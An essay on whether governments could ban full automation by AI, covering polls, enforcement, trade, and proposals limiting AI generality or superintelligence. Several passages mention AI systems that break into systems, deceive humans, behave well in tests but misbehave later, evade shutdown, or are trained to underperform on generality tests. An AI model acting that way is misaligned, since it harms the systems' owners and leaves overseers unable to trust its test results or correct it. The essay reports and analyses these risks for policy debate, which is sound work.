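American voters oppose bans on replacing workers with AI in most industries, although large majorities want the government to keep AI under control. The Argument's *Americans want artisanal code* reports a mid-2026 poll in which software engineering was the only profession where more people supported such a ban than opposed it, by 44% to 41%. Manufacturing was tied at 44%. For many of the other bans, opposition exceeded support by at least ten points.

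Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that the magazine polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. With a sample of that size, a three-point lead is within the margin of error. Jain also reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. He expects opinion to move quickly if people see harm in their own lives, as it did when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

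### Why people can want oversight without a ban

Polls find broad support for human control of AI. In an AFL-CIO poll, 95% wanted a human to make final employment decisions, though the AFL-CIO, a union federation, campaigns on the subject. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many say the same of protecting workers. In the same poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast. But wanting AI to develop more slowly is different from wanting to stop it, a distinction CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also draws from its own September poll.

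If views on bans are similar among adults and registered voters, at least 36% of Americans think human control is very important but do not support even the most popular ban. These views are consistent, because a law that requires a manager to make every dismissal decision still lets her replace the whole department with software. Such a law mainly helps people who want somebody to hear their side. Senator Markey's office gives the example of a worker who tried to appeal an automated decision and received only automated emails. He needed a person to answer him, which is a much smaller demand than keeping people in every job.

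Survey questions about the importance of human control over AI leave out what it would cost. A ban on driverless lorries might make deliveries more expensive, and some people who want AI under human control would not pay the higher price.

Much of the opposition to automation may disappear as AI improves. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 American adults whether they supported automating a range of occupations, first with the AI of the time and then with AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. If people react the same way to real improvements in AI, a ban will lose support just as AI becomes capable enough for the ban to make a difference.

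People rejected AI in a few occupations, including clergy, childcare workers and therapists, however well it performed. A law reserving these jobs for humans might stay popular. But someone who fears losing control to AI would care more about who runs the army or the power stations, and public opinion might not protect those jobs the same way.

### Could angry workers win a ban?

Mass job losses might create the support that a ban lacks today. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred propose using anger over lost jobs to win a lasting international ban on research into the most powerful AI. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne had suggested using AI accidents as warnings, but Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, a very large one may come too late, and a deceptive AI system might give no warning at all. Job losses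 are harder to explain away, and they could bring in unions and small businesses that would otherwise take little interest in AI safety.

This strategy depends on rapid job losses. If they are gradual, some workers will find new jobs, governments can calm the rest with small concessions, and people may blame themselves for failing to retrain. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that opponents of advanced AI might have to support faster automation for a time and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

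They admit that this is ethically dubious. Mass unemployment might bring an authoritarian government to power, and skilled people without work might be more willing to use AI for attacks. The plan also seems to need some activists to speed up automation while others organise its victims, and it could collapse if the public found out.

The backlash might also come too late if AI becomes dangerous before it replaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that investors will stop paying for better models unless companies can first sell the existing ones, so widespread automation should come before the most dangerous systems. That is plausible, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test. Investors may also keep paying for years in the hope of later profits.

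Sterri and Skjelbred do not think banning the deployment of AI would be enough, and that is all most bans on full automation would do. They call this a temporary victory at best, since investors could keep funding research while campaigning for repeal. After repeal, companies might release much more powerful systems all at once.

Park and Tegmark (2023), in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment*, give a reason to doubt that workers would unite. They argue that people whose jobs AI has already taken need help from people whose jobs it will take later, but the second group underestimates the danger and waits. They cite digital artists, some of whom dismissed the threat from image generators in 2022 and were caught unprepared a year later. Park and Tegmark derive their prediction from game theory and illustrate it with historical examples, but they did not survey workers.

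In their model, a movement to protect workers has *m* separate groups and a movement to replace them has *n*. They fight a series of battles, and a movement loses the whole conflict once it has been driven back through all its groups. If the second movement has *s* times the resources of the first, the workers' chance of winning is

q = (1 − (sm/n)^m) / (1 − (sm/n)^(m+n))

or m/(m + n) when sm = n. Suppose the companies and their allies are twice as strong and have four groups. The workers' chance of winning is 52% if they form a single group, 33% if they form two and only 6% if they form four.

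Each member supports uniting if the better chance of winning is worth more than the cost:

(q if united − q if divided) × b/(eʳ − 1) > c

Here *b* is what victory is worth to the member each year, *r* is their annual discount rate and *c* is the one-off cost of joining. Suppose victory is worth $1,000 a year, joining costs $2,000, and the choice is between one group and four. Someone with a discount rate of 5% should value unity at about $8,900 and join. Someone with a rate of 50% should value it at about $700 and stay out. Anyone who wrongly believes their own job is safe should also stay out.

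AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test either argument directly. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence on whether worry leads to action, from a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. In the control group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. Almost 43% of the whole sample said they would sign a petition on the subject, but only about 3% did. More than half of those who signed chose a petition that balanced promoting AI with protecting workers.

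Some participants read a fictional politician's statement before being offered the petitions. A pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points. Optimistic and balanced statements lowered willingness to sign a petition by about three points. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians hesitate to campaign on AI.

The drop from 43% to 3% supports Park and Tegmark's view that having to make even a small effort can stop people acting together, although a worker who had just lost her job might do much more. The Argument's poll counts against the strongest version of their claim. Few voters are software engineers, so most of those who wanted to protect software engineers were defending someone else's job, though supporting a ban in a poll takes almost no effort.

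A direct threat to their jobs may influence workers more than a speech. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anelli and colleagues showed workers videos of a language model doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected their support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. This may be somewhat encouraging for Sterri and Skjelbred, whose strategy depends on workers demanding limits on AI and not just money.

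However, many workers might give up their jobs for money. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India. Most workers said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their pay, while 20% would stay even if offered 120% of their pay. People who thought AI was more likely to take their job would accept less, though Jacobs can't tell whether the belief caused this. A government could probably shrink a protest movement by paying people, but the payments might not satisfy those who valued the work itself.

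Anger over automation could also help parties that are unlikely to support a ban. Jacobs notes that past automation has coincided with rising support for right-wing populists, even in countries with welfare payments. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) analysed 1.5 million speeches in 33 national parliaments from 2023 to 2026 and found that radical-right parties favour adopting AI, as mainstream conservatives do. The radical left supported restrictions most clearly. Across all parties, 55.2% of the responses speakers proposed were about investment and adoption, while 21.8% were about regulation or restriction, which includes modest safeguards as well as bans. Parties in government leaned further towards adoption than those in opposition. Even in 2026, less than 1% of speeches were about AI and work.

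Rapid layoffs might make unity more likely. Park and Tegmark say that people who still have jobs need to realise that they too face a serious and imminent threat, and seeing others around them laid off would make it harder to ignore. But executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment only slightly over three years. If they are right, groups that already have bargaining power, such as dockworkers, may win protection for themselves long before there is a mass movement for a general ban.

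### Complying on paper

Passing a ban would not be enough if firms could obey it without changing what they do. Suppose an imaging company's software reads a million scans a year with no staff, and the government bans firms without human workers. The company could comply by hiring one person for $60,000 a year to switch on its servers each morning, which would add six cents to the cost of each scan.

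Lawmakers could instead require people to play a meaningful part, but enforcement could depend heavily on a single phrase. The No Robot Bosses Act, a bill Senator Markey has proposed, would prohibit employers from "primarily relying" on automated systems for decisions such as hiring and firing. As under California's SB 947, an employer could deny having done so, and an investigator would have to find out how much the system had influenced the manager's thinking.

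A minimum ratio of staff to output would be harder to evade. If the law required one employee for every 20,000 scans, the company would need 50 people. But it would still have no reason to give them useful work, so the law would become a staffing mandate, with all the drawbacks of one. The company could also move its software and profits into a separate business, leaving the staff in a subsidiary that did very little.

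If the law reserved diagnosis for doctors, a company could rename the task. Its software might produce a "measurement summary" giving the size and position of a growth and the probability that it was cancer, and a doctor could copy this into a report. English clothiers used a similar trick when they claimed that their gig mills were not the machines Parliament had banned. A regulator could ask whether a surgeon would operate on the basis of the summary alone, but it would need a similar test for every reserved task and would have to update its answers as the software changed.

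A hospital might send its scans to an automated company abroad. A domestic ban on firms without staff would not apply to the supplier, and the hospital itself would still employ people. For medical reports, the government could close this gap by requiring a doctor licensed in the country to make the diagnosis. It would be much harder to do the same for accounting, translation or software bought through a chain of suppliers. A customer might not know whether people had done the work, and a foreign supplier could employ a few people just to appear compliant.

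### What inspectors could see

Tax offices could probably find the most obvious violations without visiting firms. They already know roughly how much most firms earn and how many people they employ, so a company with $100 million in sales and one employee would stand out. But the same check would also pick out property companies and firms that get most of their income from royalties, which can earn a lot with few staff even without AI.

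The United States has roughly six million firms with employees, so 1,000 inspectors who each visited 100 firms a year would take 60 years to visit them all. Inspectors could start with the largest firms, and workers, unions and competitors could report violations. But a start-up that never employed anyone would have no dismissed workers to report it.

An inspector could count people, read job descriptions and check how long reviewers spent on each case. The inspector would find it harder to tell whether the reviewers influenced decisions, since even sensors could not reliably identify the careful reviewers in the coding experiment. Planting errors to see whether reviewers catch them would be a better test, but the inspector would need access to the firm's software and help from somebody who understood the job.

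Computing power is easier to monitor than workplaces, at least for now. Training the most powerful models takes large data centres full of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. These centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. A government could watch a few hundred such sites far more closely than millions of workplaces.

A ban may become harder to enforce if training gets cheaper. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in ten years. Many more organisations could then train one, and they could do it at a much smaller site. Controls on chips could slow this down, but better training methods would let people do more with the chips they already had.

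Monitoring computing power would not be enough to enforce a ban on full automation, because a data centre looks much the same whether its models are helping accountants or replacing them. Inspectors at data centres could help enforce limits on what companies build, such as those in the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, but they could not tell whether a bank had kept its staff. A ban on full automation would therefore need workplace inspections even if governments knew where every advanced chip was.

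### Competition from countries without a ban

President Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down because he thinks China would gain an advantage. The same argument applies to a ban on full automation. If a country with a ban grew at 2% a year and an equally large economy without one grew at 10%, the second would be about 4.5 times as large after 20 years. It could spend far more on its armed forces, and its exports would undercut firms that still had to employ people. Companies and investors might leave the country with the ban long before then.

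The strength of this argument depends on what the ban covers. Even a law that reserved a tenth of all tasks for people could become very expensive once machines did far more work than today, as the earlier example showed. A country could probably bear the economic cost of acting alone at first, but the pressure to repeal the ban would grow as AI improved.

Supporters can reply that countries could protect themselves through trade rules. If a product costs $100 to make with human workers and $40 without them, a $60 charge on the automated import would remove its advantage at home. The EU already charges importers of some goods for the carbon emitted in making them, and American law blocks imports from the Chinese region of Xinjiang unless the importer can show that no forced labour was involved. But customs officers can't tell from a finished product whether people made it, so they would have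 to rely on documents and factory inspections abroad. The charge also wouldn't help exporters, who would still have to sell at $100 in countries where the automated product cost $40.

World trade law might allow such a charge. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted American restrictions on shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets, even though the shrimp were no different. A government defending a charge on automation would need to show a comparable public purpose, and preserving human control of the economy is much less familiar as a purpose than protecting an endangered species.

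A group of countries with bans could use tariffs to put more pressure on the rest. If a country gained $60 billion a year from full automation and sold the group $500 billion of goods a year, a tariff of more than 12% would cost it more than it gained, assuming that its exporters paid the whole tariff and sold as much as before. The threat would be weak if the group was small, and a large economy such as China could retaliate.

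A treaty would be better than a trade war if governments could agree on one. They might agree if each feared losing control to its own machines more than it wanted an advantage over the others. Chinese courts have made it costlier to dismiss workers whom AI replaces, as the Hangzhou ruling showed, but China's leaders still promote AI in industry. Inspectors would also need much more access than under an arms treaty. They can count missile silos from space, but they would have to enter offices and factories to see what people did there.

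*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment in seven countries, found only a modest preference for international over national rules on AI in the workplace, but a stronger one for military AI. A treaty that kept people in command of weapons might therefore win voters' support more easily than one about ordinary jobs, and it would address the part of the competition that governments fear most. It would also be among the hardest to check, because armies hide how their weapons work.

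### When a temporary ban doesn't end

Some supporters would accept a ban that lasted only until researchers had made AI safer, but a temporary ban can become permanent. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Germany suspended its oldest nuclear reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last ones shut in 2023.

Other pauses have ended quickly. In 1974 biologists agreed to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and they resumed them after a conference the following year recommended safety rules. The biologists could describe the precautions that would let them start again, but it is harder to say what would justify ending a ban on full automation. A test might show that an AI system behaved well, but not that it would still do so once it no longer needed people. If the law required proof of safety, people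 might never be able to supply it.

The people whose jobs depended on the ban would also have a reason to defend it, as petrol station attendants and their employers did in Oregon. If the ban lasted for generations, people would lose whatever medicine and prosperity only full automation could provide, and that loss could be enormous. A treaty might be especially hard to end if every government feared that the others would race ahead as soon as it lapsed.

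Sterri and Skjelbred worry about the opposite failure, that a ban would collapse too soon. Which failure is more likely depends largely on how much the ban costs. Oregon's rule cost little enough to last, but a ban on full automation would cost more as AI improved, so early repeal is a serious possibility in a democracy.

A sudden repeal could be more disruptive than no ban. If the cost of automating a job halved every year, a job that cost $80,000 to automate when the ban began would cost $2,500 five years later. If the ban were repealed at that point, firms that might have replaced their workers over several years could do it within months.

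Legislators could reduce both risks by giving the ban an expiry date, so that extending it required a new vote, and by lifting it in stages. They might let firms automate a fifth of the protected jobs each year, and halt further automation if accidents or unemployment rose too far. Lifting the ban gradually would give people time to find other work and regulators time to learn from mistakes. It would help much less against an AI system that waited until the last stage to misbehave.

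## Could narrow AI deliver the benefits instead?

A ban on full automation would require workplace inspections to enforce, and it would give up some of the gains from AI. An alternative is to restrict which AI systems are allowed and let employers use the permitted ones as they like. Supporters of this approach think that narrow AI, under human direction, could provide most of the medicine and prosperity that others expect from general AI. If they are right, a country could keep out the most dangerous systems and still get most of these benefits. But the restriction might not preserve the need for human workers, because many narrow systems together could perhaps do all the work.

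### Aguirre's three properties

The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, which published the open letter against superintelligence. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task and adapting to new ones) and intelligence (competence at cognitive work). A chess program can beat any human but can't do anything else. A chatbot can answer questions on almost every subject but may need a person to direct it. A self-driving car acts on its own, but only on roads. Aguirre thinks people can govern tools like these, but a system with all three properties, at or above the level of the most capable people, could replace people wholesale.

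He wants governments to track the computing power that companies use for AI and to cap it both in training, to limit how powerful a system could become, and in operation, to limit how fast it could work. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips, so he expects governments to be able to enforce the caps through the supply chain, partly with security features built into the chips. The most capable systems would need strong safety guarantees before anyone built or deployed them, while specialised systems would face lighter rules.

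Aguirre would also make developers of systems that combine the three properties strictly liable for harm, so they would have to pay even if they had been careful. More limited systems would get a safe harbour that exempts them from this liability. Suppose a system has one chance in 1,000 each year of causing $10 billion of damage. Strict liability would add an expected $10 million a year to the developer's costs, giving the developer a reason to build an exempt tool instead.

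Liability works less well for larger disasters. If an AI system had a 0.1% chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage, the expected harm would be $10 billion a year. But a developer worth $100 billion could lose only what it had, so its expected cost would be only $100 million a year. In an extinction, nobody would be left to sue. Caps are therefore more important than liability for the outcomes Aguirre fears most.

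How far his plan would prevent full automation depends on which of the three properties the permitted systems lack. If they lack autonomy, somebody has to direct them, but one person might direct work that once employed a thousand. If they lack generality, they could still run a whole radiology department, with one system scheduling patients, another reading scans and a third writing reports. If they lack high intelligence, they could take over routine office work but not the work of experts. A cap on each system's speed would not help much if a company could run a million slow copies.

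Aguirre accepts that tools would be "highly disruptive", and he wants new ways to share the benefits. He doesn't rule out building more independent systems once scientists understand how to do it safely and humanity as a whole has chosen to.

### A limit on generality

In *A proposal to prevent job losses from AGI*, a post on his blog Inverted Passion, the entrepreneur Paras Chopra suggests that governments measure how general each new AI system is, much as they test car engines for pollution. They would base the measure on cognitive abilities that psychologists already test in adults, and revise it perhaps every quarter. Companies could freely release narrow AI that helps people, such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but could not deploy a system that scored above a set level of generality. Chopra says people can supply general intelligence where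 a problem needs it.

This proposal is simpler than Aguirre's and more directly targets AI's ability to replace workers. But Chopra does not say where the limit should be, and the proposal's effects depend mostly on that. A very low limit would ban the chatbots that millions of people use, while a limit at the level of an average adult might come too late to protect many office workers' jobs.

He also treats narrow AI as AI that augments people, but that depends partly on the employer. A hospital could use the same image-reading software to help twelve radiologists or to replace eleven of them. The limit would protect people whose jobs mix many kinds of work much better than it would protect people who do one thing all day.

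Chopra would restrict deployment but not research. A laboratory could therefore build a system above the limit, and it might use that system to do its own research unless the law counted this as deployment. A deployment rule would probably not have covered the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, an American bill, would restrict both development and deployment. According to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, the next day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

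Accounts of the bill disagree about whether it covers AI that only matches human ability, probably because its sponsors changed the definition. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in many areas. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* repeated this when it reported their announcement of 3 September. Their press release for the bill's introduction three weeks later, republished in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, instead defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity also counts.

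The difference is crucial for full automation because an employer could replace a worker with a cheaper AI system that only equalled her at everything she did. The earlier summary's definition might have blocked the full automation of office work, but the later one would allow it unless the AI broke some other part of the law.

The clause about disempowering humanity probably wouldn't close this gap. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes it as covering systems that can "plan and execute" humanity's destruction or disempowerment. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence through thousands of separate decisions to automate, so no system needs to plan anything.

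Another clause in the bill may have more effect. It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, from Hong Kong's HK01, adds evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. OpenAI's agents have already carried out such an attack, so the clause could apply to existing general models. The sponsors want a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but nobody knows how to remove a model's ability to deceive and leave its other abilities intact.

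Casar also wants to stop AI from developing new AI "instead of humans". According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which models build better versions of themselves without human input. This is the closest the bill comes to a ban on full automation, but it would protect only the work of developing AI, which most general bans would leave unprotected.

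### The pause and the penalties

The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until the new department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. The House version generally counts a system as advanced if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations, though the department's head could adjust this figure every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model for a particular use), or deploy one that was not already on the market. After the pause, developers would need federal approval before deploying an advanced system.

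Employers could apparently keep using the models already on sale, so the pause would not stop them from automating jobs. But it might delay some narrow tools. For example, a hospital software company would have to fine-tune a large general model to make it specialize in reading scans, and the pause would forbid that.

Decision-makers who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry, and the government could dissolve companies. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that companies could also forfeit intellectual property and other assets. These penalties are far heavier than those in California's SB 947 and closer in scale to the harm the sponsors fear. But they also make a vague definition more dangerous, because a developer could face prison over a disagreement about what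 counts as "most domains".

S. 2938, a milder bill from 2025, defines superintelligence differently and would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme. The text in ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) counts a system as superintelligent only if it has, or could easily acquire, every characteristic on a list. According to Congress Docket, the list includes operating autonomously for long periods and superhuman cognitive performance, and the bill's threshold for advanced AI is 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the Sanders and Casar bill. Requiring every characteristic makes the definition resemble Aguirre's, but it also lets developers avoid the definition if their system lacks just one. Testing alone would not prevent full automation, because an AI system could pass every safety test and still replace all human workers.

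By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed a less detailed statement from ControlAI, a group that campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. The signatories welcomed specialised AI in science and medicine, warned that superintelligence would threaten national and global security, and asked for binding regulation of the most powerful systems, but they did not specify a threshold. A law that banned only superintelligence would have the same gap as the American bill, because machines could replace workers without surpassing them.

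The American bill has better prospects since the elections of 3 November 2026, in which Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress. The next day Yassamin Ansari, one of the House bill's original sponsors, urged her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda from "day 1", The Standard reports. Neither version of the bill has left committee. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs after the new Congress meets in January 2027. If the bill passed, President Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. His administration has ruled out mandatory licensing of new models.

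### What narrow systems have achieved

Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for "medical breakthroughs". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* describes a reply to Ansari from someone who claimed to have terminal lung cancer and asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life. Whether the bill would block such research depends on what kind of AI the research needs.

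Protein structure prediction is the best case for narrow AI. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. In a 2020 contest to predict structures that other scientists had measured but not yet published, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 placed the protein's backbone with a median error of 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of an atom. The next best method had an error of 2.8 ångströms. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, about a thousand times as many as laboratories had measured. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

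AlphaFold's developers trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had spent half a century measuring, and they had a clear rule for scoring its predictions. Many medical problems have neither a large set of known answers nor a clear scoring rule. For example, researchers have no comparable archive of ageing treatments with known results on which to train a narrow system.

A model can help find antibiotics after training on relatively little data. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured whether each of 2,335 molecules stopped the bacterium *E. coli* from growing, then trained a model on the results. The model identified halicin, an abandoned diabetes drug, which cleared infections in mice. The team then used the model to screen more than 107 million other molecules and tested 23 of the most promising, eight of which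 worked against at least one kind of bacterium. No chemist could have tested 107 million molecules by hand, but researchers still had to test the model's candidates in the lab, and halicin has not become an approved medicine.

Evidence from patients is more limited. Insilico Medicine used one specialised AI system to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and another to design the molecule. In a trial of 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But these two groups had only 18 and 17 people, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. A larger trial would have to confirm the benefit.

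Across the drug industry, AI seems to help more with the early stages of development than with the late ones. *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase I, which mainly tests safety. Of these, 21 (88%) succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40% to 65%. In phase II, which tests whether a drug works, four out of ten succeeded, which is about the usual rate. Ten is a small sample, but so far narrow AI has been better at producing molecules that pass safety tests than at finding treatments that work.

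### What general models add

Supporters of general AI hope it can do the parts of science that narrow systems leave to people, such as connecting results from different fields, choosing a question and planning an experiment. In 2025 Google tested its AI co-scientist, a system built on the general model Gemini, by asking it how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Within two days the system proposed the explanation that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had reached after years of work but not yet published. *New Scientist* later reported that the system had access to a 2023 paper by the team that contained an important part of the answer.

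A similar dispute arose in September 2026. Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its general model Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have extended work that people had largely done. Such help could still save scientists months, but it would be augmentation and would not show that general AI can make discoveries without them.

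Neither case shows how much science would lose without general models. A fair test would give some research teams narrow tools and others the same tools plus a general model, then compare what they found over several years. Nobody seems to have run such a test. General models also improve quickly, so a disappointing result from 2025 or 2026 would be weak evidence about 2030.

The boundary between narrow and general AI is also blurred in practice, since a general model can run AlphaFold just as a biologist can. The choice is often whether people or general AI will direct the narrow tools. Chopra's answer, that people can supply the generality, would then mainly slow science down. In the earlier example, fully automated research cut a drug's twelve-year wait to 8.4 years. If people with narrow tools did the four years of research three times as fast, the drug would arrive after 9.3 years. The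 gap would be much wider if some cures depended on ideas that people with narrow tools would never have.

### Many narrow systems joined together

A collection of narrow AI systems might replace all human workers even if none of the systems were general. The engineer Eric Drexler described this possibility in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected companies to automate AI development, so that whenever they found a task without a suitable system, automated research could build one. People could have superhuman help with every task without creating a single superintelligent agent. Drexler thought this would be safer because people would still decide what to ask for. But this approach would not keep people necessary as workers.

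Cost alone would probably not prevent narrow AI from delivering the benefits. The US Department of Labor's occupational database lists roughly 19,000 job tasks. If it cost $10 million to build a separate narrow system for each task, the whole set would cost $190 billion, less than 2% of what American employers pay in wages in a year. Some systems would cost far more, especially those that needed robots or data nobody has collected. Still, developers would have a strong incentive to build the set one profitable task at a time.

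The handoffs between tasks may be harder to automate than the tasks themselves. Suppose each scan at a hospital passes through 20 narrow systems, from booking the patient to sending the report, and each system can handle 99% of what reaches it. If failures are independent, about 82% of scans (0.99²⁰) get through all 20 steps without help, so people have to step in on about 182 of every 1,000. If each system handles 99.9%, people step in on only about 20. The hospital would still need someone, but perhaps one person instead of twelve.

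This also assumes that each system can detect cases it can't handle. If a patient has an unusual implant, a narrow system might produce a confident but wrong report instead of flagging the case for review. Hospitals would therefore want something to oversee the whole process and handle surprises, and anything that could handle every surprise would need to be quite general. This is the best reason to think that a limit on generality would keep people necessary. But fewer people would be needed as developers built narrow systems to handle the common surprises.

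The American bill's restriction on AI that develops AI might slow this process more than its ban on superintelligence would. If people had to design each new specialist AI, developers would take longer to fill the gaps, but they could still fill them eventually.

### How to measure generality

Regulators would need a way to tell which systems are too general. Chopra recommends the method in *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues. The method gives 10% of the total score to each of ten abilities, including general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning, and several kinds of memory and perception. A score of 100% means matching a well-educated adult in all of them. Hendrycks and colleagues scored OpenAI's GPT-4 at 27% and its GPT-5 at 57%.

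A single total score can be misleading. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and zero in long-term memory would get 90%, but it could never learn a job the way a new employee does. Ten specialist systems, each perfect in a different ability, would score only 10% apiece and fall below almost any limit, but an employer who connected them would have all ten abilities.

Psychologists also designed such tests for people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who does well on a reasoning test can usually also follow a conversation and remember it the next day. The abilities of AI systems are much more uneven, so their test scores are a poorer guide to which jobs they can do. A regulator could add tests based on real projects, such as the Remote Labor Index, but these take longer to run and need human judges.

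To extend Chopra's comparison with car engines, developers could cheat a generality test much as Volkswagen cheated emissions tests. In the 2015 scandal, the company had installed software in about 11 million diesel cars that recognised a test and cut pollution while it lasted. A developer could train a model to fail parts of a generality test, and customers could restore the missing ability afterwards with extra training or tools. The early summary of the Sanders and Casar bill covered this case by including systems that developers could "easily" modify to reach the forbidden level. To apply that rule, regulators would have to try modifying each system themselves.

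Computing power is easier to measure, but it doesn't reliably separate narrow AI from general AI. For many models, the number of operations used in training is roughly

6 × parameters × pieces of training data

where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Applied to Evo 2, a model of DNA from the Arc Institute with 40 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code, this gives about 2.2 × 10²⁴. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion pieces of text, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴.

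| System | Purpose | Training operations | Share of the House bill's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | under 10²² | under 0.1% |
| Evo 2 | DNA | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| GPT-4 | General | about 2 × 10²⁵ (Epoch AI's estimate) | 200% |

A limit of 10²⁵ training operations would not have affected AlphaFold, which supports the claim that some of the most useful science needs little computing power. But it would also have allowed DeepSeek-V3, a general model, while ruling out a DNA model trained with five times as much computing power as Evo 2. If biologists kept scaling up their models while developers of general models found ways to use less computing power, the limit would apply to more of the narrow systems that Casar wants to encourage and fewer of the general ones that worry him.

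Regulators could choose which systems to examine based on computing power and then test those for generality, with an exemption for models trained only on biological data. They would also need to watch for employers connecting narrow AI systems into something more general. The developers of those systems might not know this had happened, so inspectors would have to examine the software in the workplace, which a limit on AI systems was supposed to make unnecessary.
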